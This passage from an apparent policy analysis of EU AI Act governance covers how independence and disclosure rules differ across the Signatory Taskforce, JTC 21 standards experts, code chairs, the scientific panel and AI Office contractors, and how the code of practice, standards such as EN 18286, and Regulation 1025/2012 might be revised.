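### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies join the Signatory Taskforce as interested parties, so a rule on independence would make no sense. The European Commission said the taskforce's fourth meeting covered the safety and copyright chapters, which caused the most conflict during the drafting.

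If participants in these meetings informally agree on what a word such as "appropriate" means, they could weaken a duty without changing the text. The AI Office should therefore publish every interpretation it adopts after the meetings and let outsiders comment on it. The scientific panel could review the technical interpretations.

### Who has to be independent?

| Role | Ties to AI providers | Disclosure |
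|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 experts | Allowed; company employees may draft | No public list of experts or employers |
| Chairs of the code | No interest that might affect their impartiality | Declarations to the AI Office, which might publish them |
| Scientific panel | No employment, and no contract that could affect independence | Names, CVs and declarations of interest are public |
| Advisory Forum | Allowed, but the membership must be balanced | List of members is public |
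| AI Office contractors | Depends on the contract; experts who formally evaluate a model for the Commission must be independent of providers | Some winners have announced their contracts; the tests stay private |
| Signatory Taskforce | Members are the signatories themselves | List of signatories is public |

The rules are strictest for the panel, which can only advise, and loosest for JTC 21's experts, whose text can give companies a presumption of conformity. This difference is partly justified because JTC 21 needs engineers from companies, and the national bodies' votes act as a check on them, whereas the panel has to advise on enforcement against those same companies.

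That justifies letting company employees draft standards, but not keeping their employers secret. Sixty specialists agreed to publish their interests in order to join the panel. The Ombudsman has asked for more openness, but much less than the Commission already requires of its own advisers.

### Revising the code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. The article doesn't specify how often to review them or who would draft a new version. The Office will probably appoint independent chairs again, as it did for the code on AI-generated content. If it chose current panel members as chairs, it would have to decide whether they could also advise on enforcing the text they were rewriting.

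Because the code is voluntary, a new version would presumably apply only to companies that agreed to it. They would then have the same bargaining power as in 2025, when the chairs needed their signatures. They might be more cautious about leaving, though, now that the AI Office can fine them under the Act.

The Office can also influence how companies apply the code without reopening it. For example, the European Commission's October 2026 report on dividing responsibility for risk recommends which steps companies should take first. Such guidance is much quicker than a revision and works well for details. Using it to settle a major dispute, such as where to set a risk tier, would bypass the public drafts and consultations that gave the code much of its legitimacy.

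### The next edition of a standard

The experts in JTC 21 normally stay responsible for a standard after publication. For EN 18286, the next edition can address any technical comments left over from the Formal Vote. A fast-track standard would need a new edition sooner, to address the postponed Enquiry comments, but no AI standard is known to have been published this way.

A correction would still take a long time. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its Enquiry to its citation. If the new edition of a fast-track standard took as long, companies could rely on a flawed test for about a year after publication, even if the corrected draft were ready the day the standard was published. The experts would also have to write the correction while some of them were still finishing the other first editions. JTC 21 should therefore use the fast track only where the Enquiry comments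 are minor.

### Reforming the standardisation regulation

The Commission's October 2026 proposal would amend Regulation 1025/2012 to include clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications. Deadlines alone would not have kept the AI standards on schedule, since CEN and CENELEC missed both of theirs. Clearer rules on common specifications could help more, because they would give the Commission a credible alternative when a committee falls behind.

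To make standardisation more inclusive, the EESC (the advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups) wants more funding, simpler access, clearer governance of technical committees and easier public access to standards. It also wants each standardisation request assessed for compliance with fundamental rights before work begins.

For the AI Act, such an assessment might have shown in 2023 that the Commission had not settled how much inequality the law tolerates when it asked JTC 21 to deal with bias. The Commission could then have answered that question itself or kept it out of the standards before the experts spent years on the drafts.

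Parliament and Council still have to agree on the reform. It will probably come too late for most of the first AI standards, but it could apply to their second editions and to any standard for general-purpose models.
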